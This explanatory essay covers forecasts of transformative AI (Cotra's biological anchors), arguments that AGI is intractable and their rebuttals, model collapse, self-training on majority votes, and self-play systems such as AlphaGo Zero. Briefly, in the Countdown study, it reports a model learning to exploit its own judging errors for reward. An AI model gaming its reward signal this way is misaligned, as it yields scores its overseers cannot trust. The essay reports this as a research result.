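Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and this choice alone moves the median price from $56 trillion to $5.6 quintillion.

Her case for short horizons was that much useful work breaks down into small steps. A model that handles customer service calls can learn most of what it needs by predicting the next word, so it gets feedback almost at once. The case for long horizons was that natural selection acted over generations that lasted years, and that some abilities with slow rewards, such as long-term planning, might be impossible to learn any faster. Neither argument gives a number for the horizon, and Epoch AI notes that nobody can calculate it directly or extrapolate it from a trend.

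Events since 2020 favour shorter horizons. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, points out that AI systems were already completing tasks that take people hours, according to METR's measurements. Alexander thinks tasks lasting years are probably unnecessary, because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. He also says keeping only the anchor he finds most plausible, with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the forecast.

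However, METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs for each lesson during training. Models trained mainly to predict the next word can complete hour-long tasks, which is evidence that long tasks don't require equally long lessons. If this continues to hold for harder work, the high-compute long-horizon anchor loses most of its support.

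### How the 2020 forecast turned out

Cotra's median estimate for when transformative AI would arrive was about 2050. Alexander thinks this is about twenty years too late, but that most of the reasoning behind it was right. Progress did come mainly from more computing, and Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper.

Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimates Alexander uses put the improvement at about 200%, or a factor of three. Combined with the growth in computing, this made AI training effectively 10.7 times larger each year instead of 3.6 times. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 140,000 instead of about 600. When John Crox put the newer figures into a revised version of the model, he got a prediction of AGI in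 2030.

Cotra relied mostly on one study, which measured how much the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen. She lowered the study's rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a simple benchmark than on a transformative model. Later research instead found much slower progress on easy tasks, such as matching the 2012 classifier, than at the frontier. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this part.

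The error greatly affects the estimated cost. If methods improve by 30% a year, the short-horizon anchor falls from $56 trillion in 2020 to about $12 trillion in 2026. If they improve threefold a year, it falls to about $76 billion. At the threefold rate, the lifetime anchor falls to under $8 million, less than developers now spend on a single large training run. Since none of those runs has produced transformative AI, either the lifetime anchor is too low or the measured progress doesn't fully apply to the abilities that are still missing.

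Superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction contests, would have done worse. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, they expected different trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and with their median answers Cotra's model gives a date of about 2090. Yudkowsky had predicted that transformative AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, partly because researchers would discover a new approach that made her calculations irrelevant. Alexander sees no such approach by early 2026. He mentions that since 2024 developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer, which some people would count as a new approach. This technique moves part of the cost from training the model to running it.

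Alexander's verdict is mostly about the growth rates. He also thinks the anchors themselves were about right, but since nobody has yet built a transformative model, he bases this on how far AI seems to have come and how far it still seems to have to go.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer in advance. He suggested that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to work from, and that even rounding its result up would have given a date far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra later moved her forecast forward by changing about five other parts of the model, so she had plenty of room to adjust it.

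David Schneider-Joseph made a more technical objection, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argued that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, however good the learning algorithms were. Alexander hadn't heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

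## The argument that no feasible amount of computing is enough

Cotra's evolution anchor puts the cost at sextillions of dollars, but that sum is finite, and cheaper chips and better methods could reduce it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no realistic sum would be enough. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could think in principle. But they claim to have proved that nobody can produce such a machine by training it on human behaviour, because the resources required grow astronomically with the complexity of the situations it has to handle. In their view, anything developers build in the next few decades would at best be a "decoy" that looks human-like.

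### Dr Ingenia's problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real developer. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour from a distribution D without errors or bias. Each example pairs a situation s, a string of up to n bits, with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, even one not yet invented, and has to find a program that fits into K bits of memory and behaves roughly as people do.

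"Roughly" is a very low standard. Let B be the set of all behaviours the program could choose from, and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s. A random choice is acceptable with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program A succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can be small, but for large n it must be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable, a random choice is right 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, the program would have to be right at least 2% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as n grows.

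This low standard makes the argument harder to answer than an earlier one by Landgrebe and Smith. Their *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* claimed that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and mind. Rapaport (2023) replied that they had only shown this to be impractical with current mathematics, and that a machine might not need a perfect model. The second objection doesn't apply to Ingenia's program, which doesn't have to be anywhere near perfect.

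### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second. One method needs n³ steps, and another needs 2^n steps because it tries every combination of n bits.

| Bits | n³ steps | 2^n steps |
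|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 90 | 0.7 milliseconds | 39 billion years |

A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more bits by the second method in the same time. According to *What is Intelligence?*, a University of Salzburg lecture on computing, 266 bits have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

Van Rooij and colleagues use "intractable" to mean NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including factoring and many kinds of timetabling. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

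### The proof

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which supplies examples of n-bit questions with yes-or-no answers, a size limit k, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most k bits answers every question correctly, or no program of that size is right with a probability above

1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ))

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, the best program in the second case beats a coin flip by less than one part in 10^30. The task is to say which case is true.

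Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable to tell whether some program can answer perfectly or none can do much better than guessing. The two cases are very different, but the perfect program may be as hard to find as the secret number inside a pseudorandom generator, and without it the answers look like noise.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it many times on the puzzle's examples, treating each question as a situation and each answer as a behaviour, then test the resulting programs on new examples and keep the best one. The method should eventually find a program that clearly beats chance if a perfect program exists, and cannot find one otherwise. It would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

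The researchers conclude that dividing the work would not help either. If developers could build separate models of language, reasoning and perception with a feasible amount of computing, combining them would have to be intractable, because otherwise the whole task would be tractable. They also apply the theorem to each of these abilities separately, because people can use language or reason about an unlimited range of situations.

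### Two meanings of D

The problem is in the step where someone gives the puzzle's examples to Ingenia's method. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that D stands for the distribution of human situations and behaviour in Ingenia's problem, but can be any distribution in the puzzle. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on the puzzle's examples, just as someone who reads English fluently may be unable to read a coded message.

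The proof works if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every possible distribution, as the appendix to the original paper assumes. But the theorem then shows only that some functions, not necessarily those describing human behaviour, are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes they respond to have the regular structure of natural images. The theorem applies to people only if human behaviour is as hard to learn as the puzzle's worst examples, and the proof includes no argument that it is.

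### Would the same proof rule out image recognition?

Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

A defender could answer that labelling photographs is a narrow task, while human intelligence is general. Van Rooij and Guest make this distinction in a footnote to their preprint, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they accept that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". But the proof doesn't support the distinction, because the formal definition of Ingenia's problem doesn't require the situations to come from many areas of life, and the puzzle itself consists of yes-or-no questions.

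The low standard for success creates another difficulty for the argument. Suppose the situation is the text of a letter so far, and the behaviour is the next word. A program that always answers "the" will give an acceptable word more often than one that picks at random from the dictionary, and its advantage won't disappear as the letter gets longer. For this part of human behaviour, even a trivial program meets the standard that the theorem supposedly shows to be infeasible.

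Van Rooij and colleagues expected people to object that current systems seem impressive. They answer that such systems are still "wrong in exponentially many situations" and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. But a system that fails in only 1% of 100-bit situations is also wrong in exponentially many of them, more than 10^28. And if every good result only means that the test was too easy, no result could count against the theory.

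The 2026 article *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeats the theorem without mentioning Guerzhoy's objection. It claims that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The preprint said that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. The published version says, more cautiously, that they "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable, domain-general way. Van Rooij was less cautious in Radboud University's press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, where she said that even astronomical resources would not get AI systems close to human-level cognition.

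### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy doesn't rule out a better proof, but he thinks it would face serious obstacles. It would first need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Without one, nobody can prove that learning such behaviour is as hard as solving a known hard problem.

A more modest proof might focus on a part of human behaviour that is especially hard to learn. For instance, people can carry out algorithms, and predicting an algorithm's output from its input alone can be extremely difficult. But people have limited working memory and often write down the steps, and a learner that sees those steps may find the task much easier. It might also find a program for the same algorithm in its training data. Machines can't learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key they never see, but that case is not interesting because people without the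 key can't predict the messages either.

The proof would also have to account for the inductive bias that every learner has. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small patterns all over a picture, so they learn from photographs much more easily than a blind search would. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find an equally suitable bias for general intelligence. He claims only that no one has proved that finding one is impossible, and he agrees with van Rooij and her co-authors that no one has proved AGI inevitable.

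### The No Free Lunch theorems

The No Free Lunch theorems are older, simpler results that seem to rule out general learning. According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), they show that no algorithm does better on average than any other when every possible problem of a given type counts equally.

A small case shows why. There are eight possible 3-bit inputs, and 2^8 = 256 ways to label each of them "yes" or "no". Suppose a learner has seen the labels of seven inputs, and all were "yes". Only two of the 256 labellings fit what it has seen, one with "yes" for the eighth input and one with "no". If both are equally likely, the learner has a 50% chance of guessing the eighth label correctly, whether or not it expects the pattern to continue, and no amount of computing would improve that chance.

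Averaging over all labellings amounts to assuming that coin flips decided every label. Almost no list of coin flips can be produced by a program much shorter than the list, so almost all the labellings in the average are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that such complex data are extremely uncommon in practice. On this view, the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and neural networks have inductive biases that suit it.

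The result changes if simpler labellings count for more, for example if a labelling's weight halves for every extra bit in its shortest program. Suppose "all eight are yes" has a program 10 bits shorter than "all are yes except the last". The odds that the eighth label is "yes" are then 1,024 to 1, so a learner that expects patterns to continue has a large advantage. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that this kind of preference for simplicity provides a "free lunch". But its algorithms for learning every kind of structured problem are impractical, because they reach the right answer only in the limit of unlimited computation.

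Logic alone can't justify the assumption that the world has structure. The philosopher David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century about the belief that nature is uniform. But people rely on this assumption whenever they learn. If the No Free Lunch theorems ruled out general learning by machines, they would rule it out for people too. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that this contradicts experience.

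In these theorems, the learner lacks information, because it can't infer anything about the other labels from the ones it has seen. The obstacle in Perfect-vs-Chance is computing time. If a perfect program exists, someone with enough examples and unlimited time could try every program of up to k bits until one worked. The examples contain the information, but an observer with limited time can't use it, as with the encrypted order to attack at dawn or dusk.

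### Worst cases and typical cases

An NP-hard problem has no known method that solves every case quickly, though many of its cases may be easy. For example, a host planning a menu for a large party might ask each guest for up to three wishes, such as "serve fish" or "no nuts", and try to grant every guest at least one. Deciding whether any menu can do this is NP-hard. If each guest lists at most two wishes, a computer can find the answer quickly, even for a million guests. Every two-wish party is also a case of the three-wish problem, so a proof that the general problem is hard doesn't show that a particular kind of party is hard to plan. Similarly, human behaviour is one kind of data among all the distributions that Ingenia's method would have to handle.

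Typical cases aren't always easy, though. Suppose a secret rule selects some of the bits in a 60-bit string, and the label is "yes" if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Trying all 2^60 selections at a billion a second would take 37 years. Someone who recognises the type of rule can treat each example as an equation and solve for the selection in well under a second, using little more than 60 examples. But if some labels are wrong at random, this method fails, and nobody knows a fast alternative that works for long strings.

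The same rule is difficult for a learner that improves in small steps. A guess with 59 bits right and one wrong does no better than a coin flip, so the learner gets no sign that it is close. A comment on the LessWrong post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* refers to research explaining why neural networks tend to find algorithms they can learn incrementally. Many human skills, by contrast, reward partial knowledge. For example, someone who knows half the words in a language understands more than someone who knows none.

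Hirahara and Nanashima show that if a computer could calculate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity quickly on average, an efficient algorithm could learn to predict the output of any unknown process that runs in a reasonable time, even one that uses randomness. A computer probably can't do this, because the algorithm could then also predict the output of pseudorandom generators that are thought to be secure. So some prediction problems are probably infeasible even in typical cases, for people as well as machines.

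A learner can still do well without predicting each outcome. For example, it can't foresee the next card from a shuffled deck, but it can learn that every remaining card is equally likely. Fortnow (2026) argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that machine learning handles complex systems this way, by using probabilities it can compute even when the process behind the data is too complex to reproduce.

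Children pick up language and ordinary human behaviour in less than twenty years, which is evidence that at least one kind of learner can feasibly learn human behaviour from examples. If evolution prepared the child's brain for the task, that preparation is itself an inductive bias. The computing needed to build a machine that learns as well would then depend on how much it takes to find a similar bias. The theorem gives no reason to think that engineers would need as much computing as Cotra's evolution anchor allows, or that they could manage with less.

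## What happens when a model learns from its own output

Researchers can test some of these claims by training language models on their own output, without anyone checking which parts are right. A model that only imitates this text gains nothing and may gradually lose knowledge it had, but one that learns to favour its most consistent answers can become much better at mathematics, at least for a while.

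### How rare content disappears

Suppose one sentence in a thousand in a model's training text is about a rare disease. The model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from those sentences and copies their frequencies, it will never mention the disease, and neither will any model that learns from its output. The chance that the topic has vanished rises to about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. If 500 topics this rare made up half of all text, about 184 would be missing after the first generation.

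Neural networks give some probability to sentences they have never seen, so a rare topic may fade instead of vanishing at once. But developers often make models choose likely words more often than the training text would justify, which removes rare content faster. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports that the method of choosing words strongly affects how severe the damage is.

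Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this process "model collapse" in 2023, and *Nature* published their study in 2024. They found that language models and image generators quickly lost diversity when they learned from the output of earlier models, and that rare content disappeared first. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model of language to prove that collapse is unavoidable if every generation learns only from model-written text. Collapse can be avoided if the training data also include human text and the amount of model-written text stays below a certain limit.

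### Keeping the original data

Developers have no reason to throw away their human-written text after each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained sequences of language models, replacing the old data with each model's output in some and adding the output to the old data in others. Replacing the data led towards collapse, while adding to it avoided collapse across a range of model sizes and designs.

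Accumulation helps because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the collection. Suppose the collection starts with 1,000 human sentences and each model adds 1,000 more. The second batch makes up half the collection, so if it happens to mention the disease too often or too rarely, the overall frequency shifts by only half as much. The third batch has a third of the effect, and so on. The variance of the frequency (its average squared error) is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the original sample, and this sum never exceeds 1.65. If each batch instead replaces the last, the variance is about ten times the original after ten batches.

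A closed program could also do this, because its author can store the human text inside it before sealing it off. Model collapse therefore doesn't prove that a closed program must deteriorate. But accumulation only prevents losses, so if the original text never mentioned the disease, adding synthetic text won't supply facts about it.

Synthetic text can still do harm when it is mixed with human text. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that models performed worse when a larger share of their training text was synthetic. They got better results by changing individual words in human text. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. This is compatible with the accumulation result, since a model can stop improving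 without getting worse from one generation to the next.

### Why imitation does not lead to improvement

A model that avoids collapse still needs something to make it improve. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) originally claimed to prove that self-training must end in collapse if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. The latest version drops that claim and makes a narrower, more convincing argument.

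Let Q be the probabilities that the current model assigns to different texts, and R those of its successor. If the successor learns to predict text drawn from Q, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the text, which no successor can reduce. D(Q‖R) is the extra error from any difference between R and Q, and it is zero only when the two are the same. With unlimited data, the best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of its parent. If a successor is better than its parent, something other than imitation must have caused the improvement, such as a rule for choosing which texts to keep.

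With limited data, the successor will differ from its parent, but only by chance. Zenil measures diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, it loses an average of 1/N of the previous generation's diversity. With 1,000 samples, losing half the diversity takes about 693 generations, but a topic that appears in one of every thousand outputs will probably be gone after two. Eventually, every output is the same. This calculation applies to models that copy frequencies, not to neural networks in general.

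Even a shrinking share of outside data can correct a model. Suppose the outside share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If sampling error is negligible, the model's original error falls to 1/(t+1) of its size after t generations, so it approaches zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Both sequences of shares shrink towards zero, which is why Zenil's original condition did not establish collapse.

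Zenil also accepts that a system can improve using only data it generates itself if something independent decides what counts as success, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a measurement of how fast a program runs. He remains doubtful about broader self-improvement, in which the system would also have to improve its own tests and might mistake agreement with itself for correctness. This doubt is close to Mahoney's argument about judging a more intelligent successor. It leaves open whether a model's agreement with itself might still be a useful guide, even if it isn't an independent one.

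### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues study this possibility in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers it is more certain of. One measure of certainty is the probability the model assigns to a whole answer. A model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and picking the likeliest word at each step doesn't always produce the likeliest answer. Finding that answer may require an enormous search, but training can do part of it in advance, so that the model later gives the answer straight away.

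Huang and colleagues describe the model as having "hidden knowledge" because its certainty helps identify good answers even when it rarely produces them. Sharpening makes this knowledge easier to use. In Xu and colleagues' terms, sharpening increases usable information without adding information about the world.

Training a model on its own output improves its accuracy only if the answers it is most certain of tend to be correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy on that question from 40% to 100%. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the same training reduces its accuracy to zero.

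He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated how quickly this happens. If p is the probability of the commonest answer, a full round of training to favour that answer changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. With β = 1, a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. In practice, each training step goes only part of the way. The formula is the same whether the commonest answer is right or wrong.

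### Judging answers and producing them

A model may also be better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Song and colleagues measured this gap in *Mind the Gap* (2024) by having models score their own answers and checking how much keeping only the highest-scoring answers improved accuracy. Their tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The results depended heavily on how the model judged. When models in the Qwen-1.5 family judged answers directly, the relative improvement was 7.46% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 4.61% for the one with 72 billion, but −6.09% for the one with 14 billion, whose judgements made the selection worse than no selection. When the models reasoned step by step before giving a score, the improvement ranged from −0.01% for the smallest model to 2.47% for the largest. In these tests, a model's judgement of its own work usually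 helped only a little.

A study by He and colleagues found a much larger benefit in a game called Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination takes some searching, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. They rewarded a small Qwen model for solutions it judged correct. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A version without that training learned when the instruction to check its work was worded one way, but not another. Around the 200th training step, its judgements became less accurate as it learned to exploit its own mistakes, but they later recovered.

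The model probably improved at Countdown by working out the consequences of arithmetic it already knew, so it gained easier access to old knowledge.

### Training on majority votes

The largest gains came from training a model to match the majority vote among its own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model answered each question 64 times, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers then trained the model on 32 of those attempts, with a reward of 1 for each that matched the label and 0 for the rest. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trained on the test questions themselves, though it never saw the correct answers.

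These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics of varying difficulty) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Training on one set of questions also improved results on the others, so the model had not merely memorised its own votes.

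Wrong votes did less damage than one might expect, because an attempt can get the right reward even when the label is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, but of 64 attempts only 4 say 12, while 10 say 15 and the other 50 are scattered over different numbers. The label is then 15, the most common answer. The 10 attempts that say 15 get a reward they shouldn't, and the 4 that say 12 don't get one they should, but the other 50 correctly get none. So 50 of the 64 rewards, or 78%, are right. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, only 37% of its labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were.

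Part of the improvement may have had little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the middle-level ones, so difficulty can't have been its only problem. Training raised its accuracy by 45 percentage points on the easiest level but only 17 on the hardest. On the easiest level, its answers also became 73% shorter on average, and it may have learned mainly to finish them and present them properly.

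Scores on GPQA changed little, by −1.4 to +4.9 points across the six models in the main comparison. This fits the view that the models were gaining access to knowledge they already had. Many science questions depend on facts, and a model that has never learned a fact can't find it by voting. But the small changes could also be explained by GPQA's multiple-choice format, which makes wrong answers less scattered, so a wrong vote produces more wrong rewards.

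### Where the gains stop

He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on its own majority-vote answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it matched or outperformed a model trained on the correct answers. Later its attempts increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. The researchers tried many settings, but even the most stable only delayed the decline until about the 1,000th training step, after roughly four passes through the problems.

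How long a model lasts before collapsing seems to depend on what it knows at the start. Among seven models, those that took longest to collapse also gained most from ordinary training with correct answers. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding certainty instead of agreement. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

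The main cause of the decline appears to be wrong votes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its votes improved and then quickly got worse, but its performance stayed stable when the researchers used the correct answers to remove the wrong labels. More votes reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a model that prefers the wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. They instead made training more cautious on questions where the vote was unreliable, and this approach matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

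But a wrong vote doesn't always make the model worse. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest came from training on other questions, because all of them adjust the same parameters. If the mistakes push those parameters in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out. Reversing 30% of the correct rewards at random left the overall direction of training unchanged, but reversing about the same share according to answer length moved the model away from the correct direction.

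Voting can therefore correct some of the model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues tested their model on 134 hard problems that it did not train on. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of them. Only about 4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

Over a longer period, small errors in a common direction can build up. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) uses this to explain another result from He and colleagues, who found that training remained stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the training, and the model takes longer to settle on an answer to it. But a bias that affects all the problems, such as a preference for a particular number, grows just as fast and can eventually make the model give the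 same answer to everything.

In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and the model votes three times. If it initially gives its preferred answer with probability p, the average push towards that answer is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is largest, at about 0.096, when p is 79%. In Ding's simulations, collapse began at roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096/F))

problems, where λ measures how strongly the common bias affects each one. With an invented λ of 0.1, the limit is about 370 problems if p is 60% and about 1,900 if p is 70%. Above 79%, a small common bias dies out however many problems there are. Real networks are more complicated, since λ can change during training. But when Ding removed the common direction from a small language model, it no longer collapsed, and when he restored it, the collapse returned.

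These findings are compatible, because mistakes that nearly cancel at the start can still cause a collapse hundreds of steps later. Wilson and colleagues studied only the first 20 steps or so, and over nine of those steps the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than they would by chance.

### New knowledge or easier access?

One way to tell the two apart is to compare the model's majority votes before and after training. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment on MATH-500, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, but the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points. About nine-tenths of the improvement was therefore easier access to answers the original model could already find by voting. Training on correct answers instead raised single-answer accuracy by 26.2 points and majority-vote accuracy by 9.9, so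 outside information helped most with the problems that voting alone couldn't solve.

Zuo and colleagues' model kept more of its gain. According to Wilson and colleagues, the accuracy of its majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the model must have done more than learn to repeat its original majority answers. It may have applied methods that worked on some problems to others, which would count as new knowledge for someone who wants an answer within a minute. However, people wrote the questions, and a closed program would need to have questions stored in advance or invent its own.

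A better experiment would begin before the model's original training. Researchers could invent 2,000 hospital wards and randomly assign each one of eight night-shift patterns. They would put the patterns of 1,000 wards into the training text and withhold the other 1,000. After training the model, they would ask it about all 2,000 wards, train it on its own answers, and ask again.

If the model's score improved on the wards in the training text, it would have gained easier access to knowledge it already had. On the secret wards, it should get about 125 right by guessing, both before and after training on its own output. The data-processing inequality rules out any real gain there, so a score of 200 would almost certainly mean that the patterns had leaked.

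The researchers could test whether the model had also gained new abilities by adding new mathematics problems. They would give the original model as much computing to answer them as the retrained model used for self-training and answering combined. If the original then did equally well, self-training would only have reduced the computing needed to reach the same answers. If it still failed on problems that the retrained model solved, the model would have gained something from self-training that repeated attempts did not provide. The problems should have long answers, because a model that makes thousands of attempts at a multiple-choice question will almost always guess correctly at least once.

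## What happens when a program can check its own attempts

When a model trains on its own majority votes, it can become increasingly certain of a wrong answer. Some tasks avoid this problem because they have a checker, a procedure outside the model that determines whether an attempt succeeded. The rules of Go settle who won, a test suite shows whether software works, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. With a checker, programs have developed abilities that nobody taught them, and in 2026 they proved previously unknown theorems.

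### Learning from the rules of a game

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games, starting from random moves. For each position, a neural network estimates how good each move is and who will probably win. A search program uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After the game, training brings the network's estimates closer to the moves the search chose and to the result. The next games use the improved network, which makes the search better too.

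After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest earlier program, 89 games to 11. In 2018, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

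The result of a game of Go is at most one bit, so AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games produced at most about 600 kilobytes of results. None of this was outside information, because the machine applied the rules itself. Apart from the random numbers that varied its play, AlphaGo Zero was a closed program during training, yet it became better than any human. The rules had always determined which moves were good, and training made that information usable. Mahoney had expected the same of chess programs that compete with modified copies of themselves.

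Even a perfect checker can check only the games a program actually plays. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, a Go program that also learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. It had found a type of position in which KataGo made serious blunders, though it wasn't better at Go in general. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer.

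### Programs that set their own exercises

Mahoney doubted that a program could improve by competing with a copy of itself on problems it had invented. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, describes a similar setup in which one language model both sets and solves programming exercises.

The model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program give a certain output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The interpreter checks each answer.

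The researchers reward the part of the model that sets exercises according to how often the model solves them, so that it doesn't set trivial or hopeless ones. An exercise that the model solves in a quarter of its attempts earns a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model this way, without any exercises written by people. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Larger models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 percentage points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Mahoney's contest can therefore work, at least for a while, but these models had already learned from a huge amount of human text. The large gain in mathematics, which the exercises didn't teach directly,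 may partly come from better access to what they had learned from that text.

### Programs that rewrite programs

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, improves programs by trial and error (Novikov et al., 2025). A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores any version of it. Google's Gemini models read some of the best versions so far, with their scores, and propose changes. The system runs and scores each new version, then keeps the most promising ones in a database for the next round.

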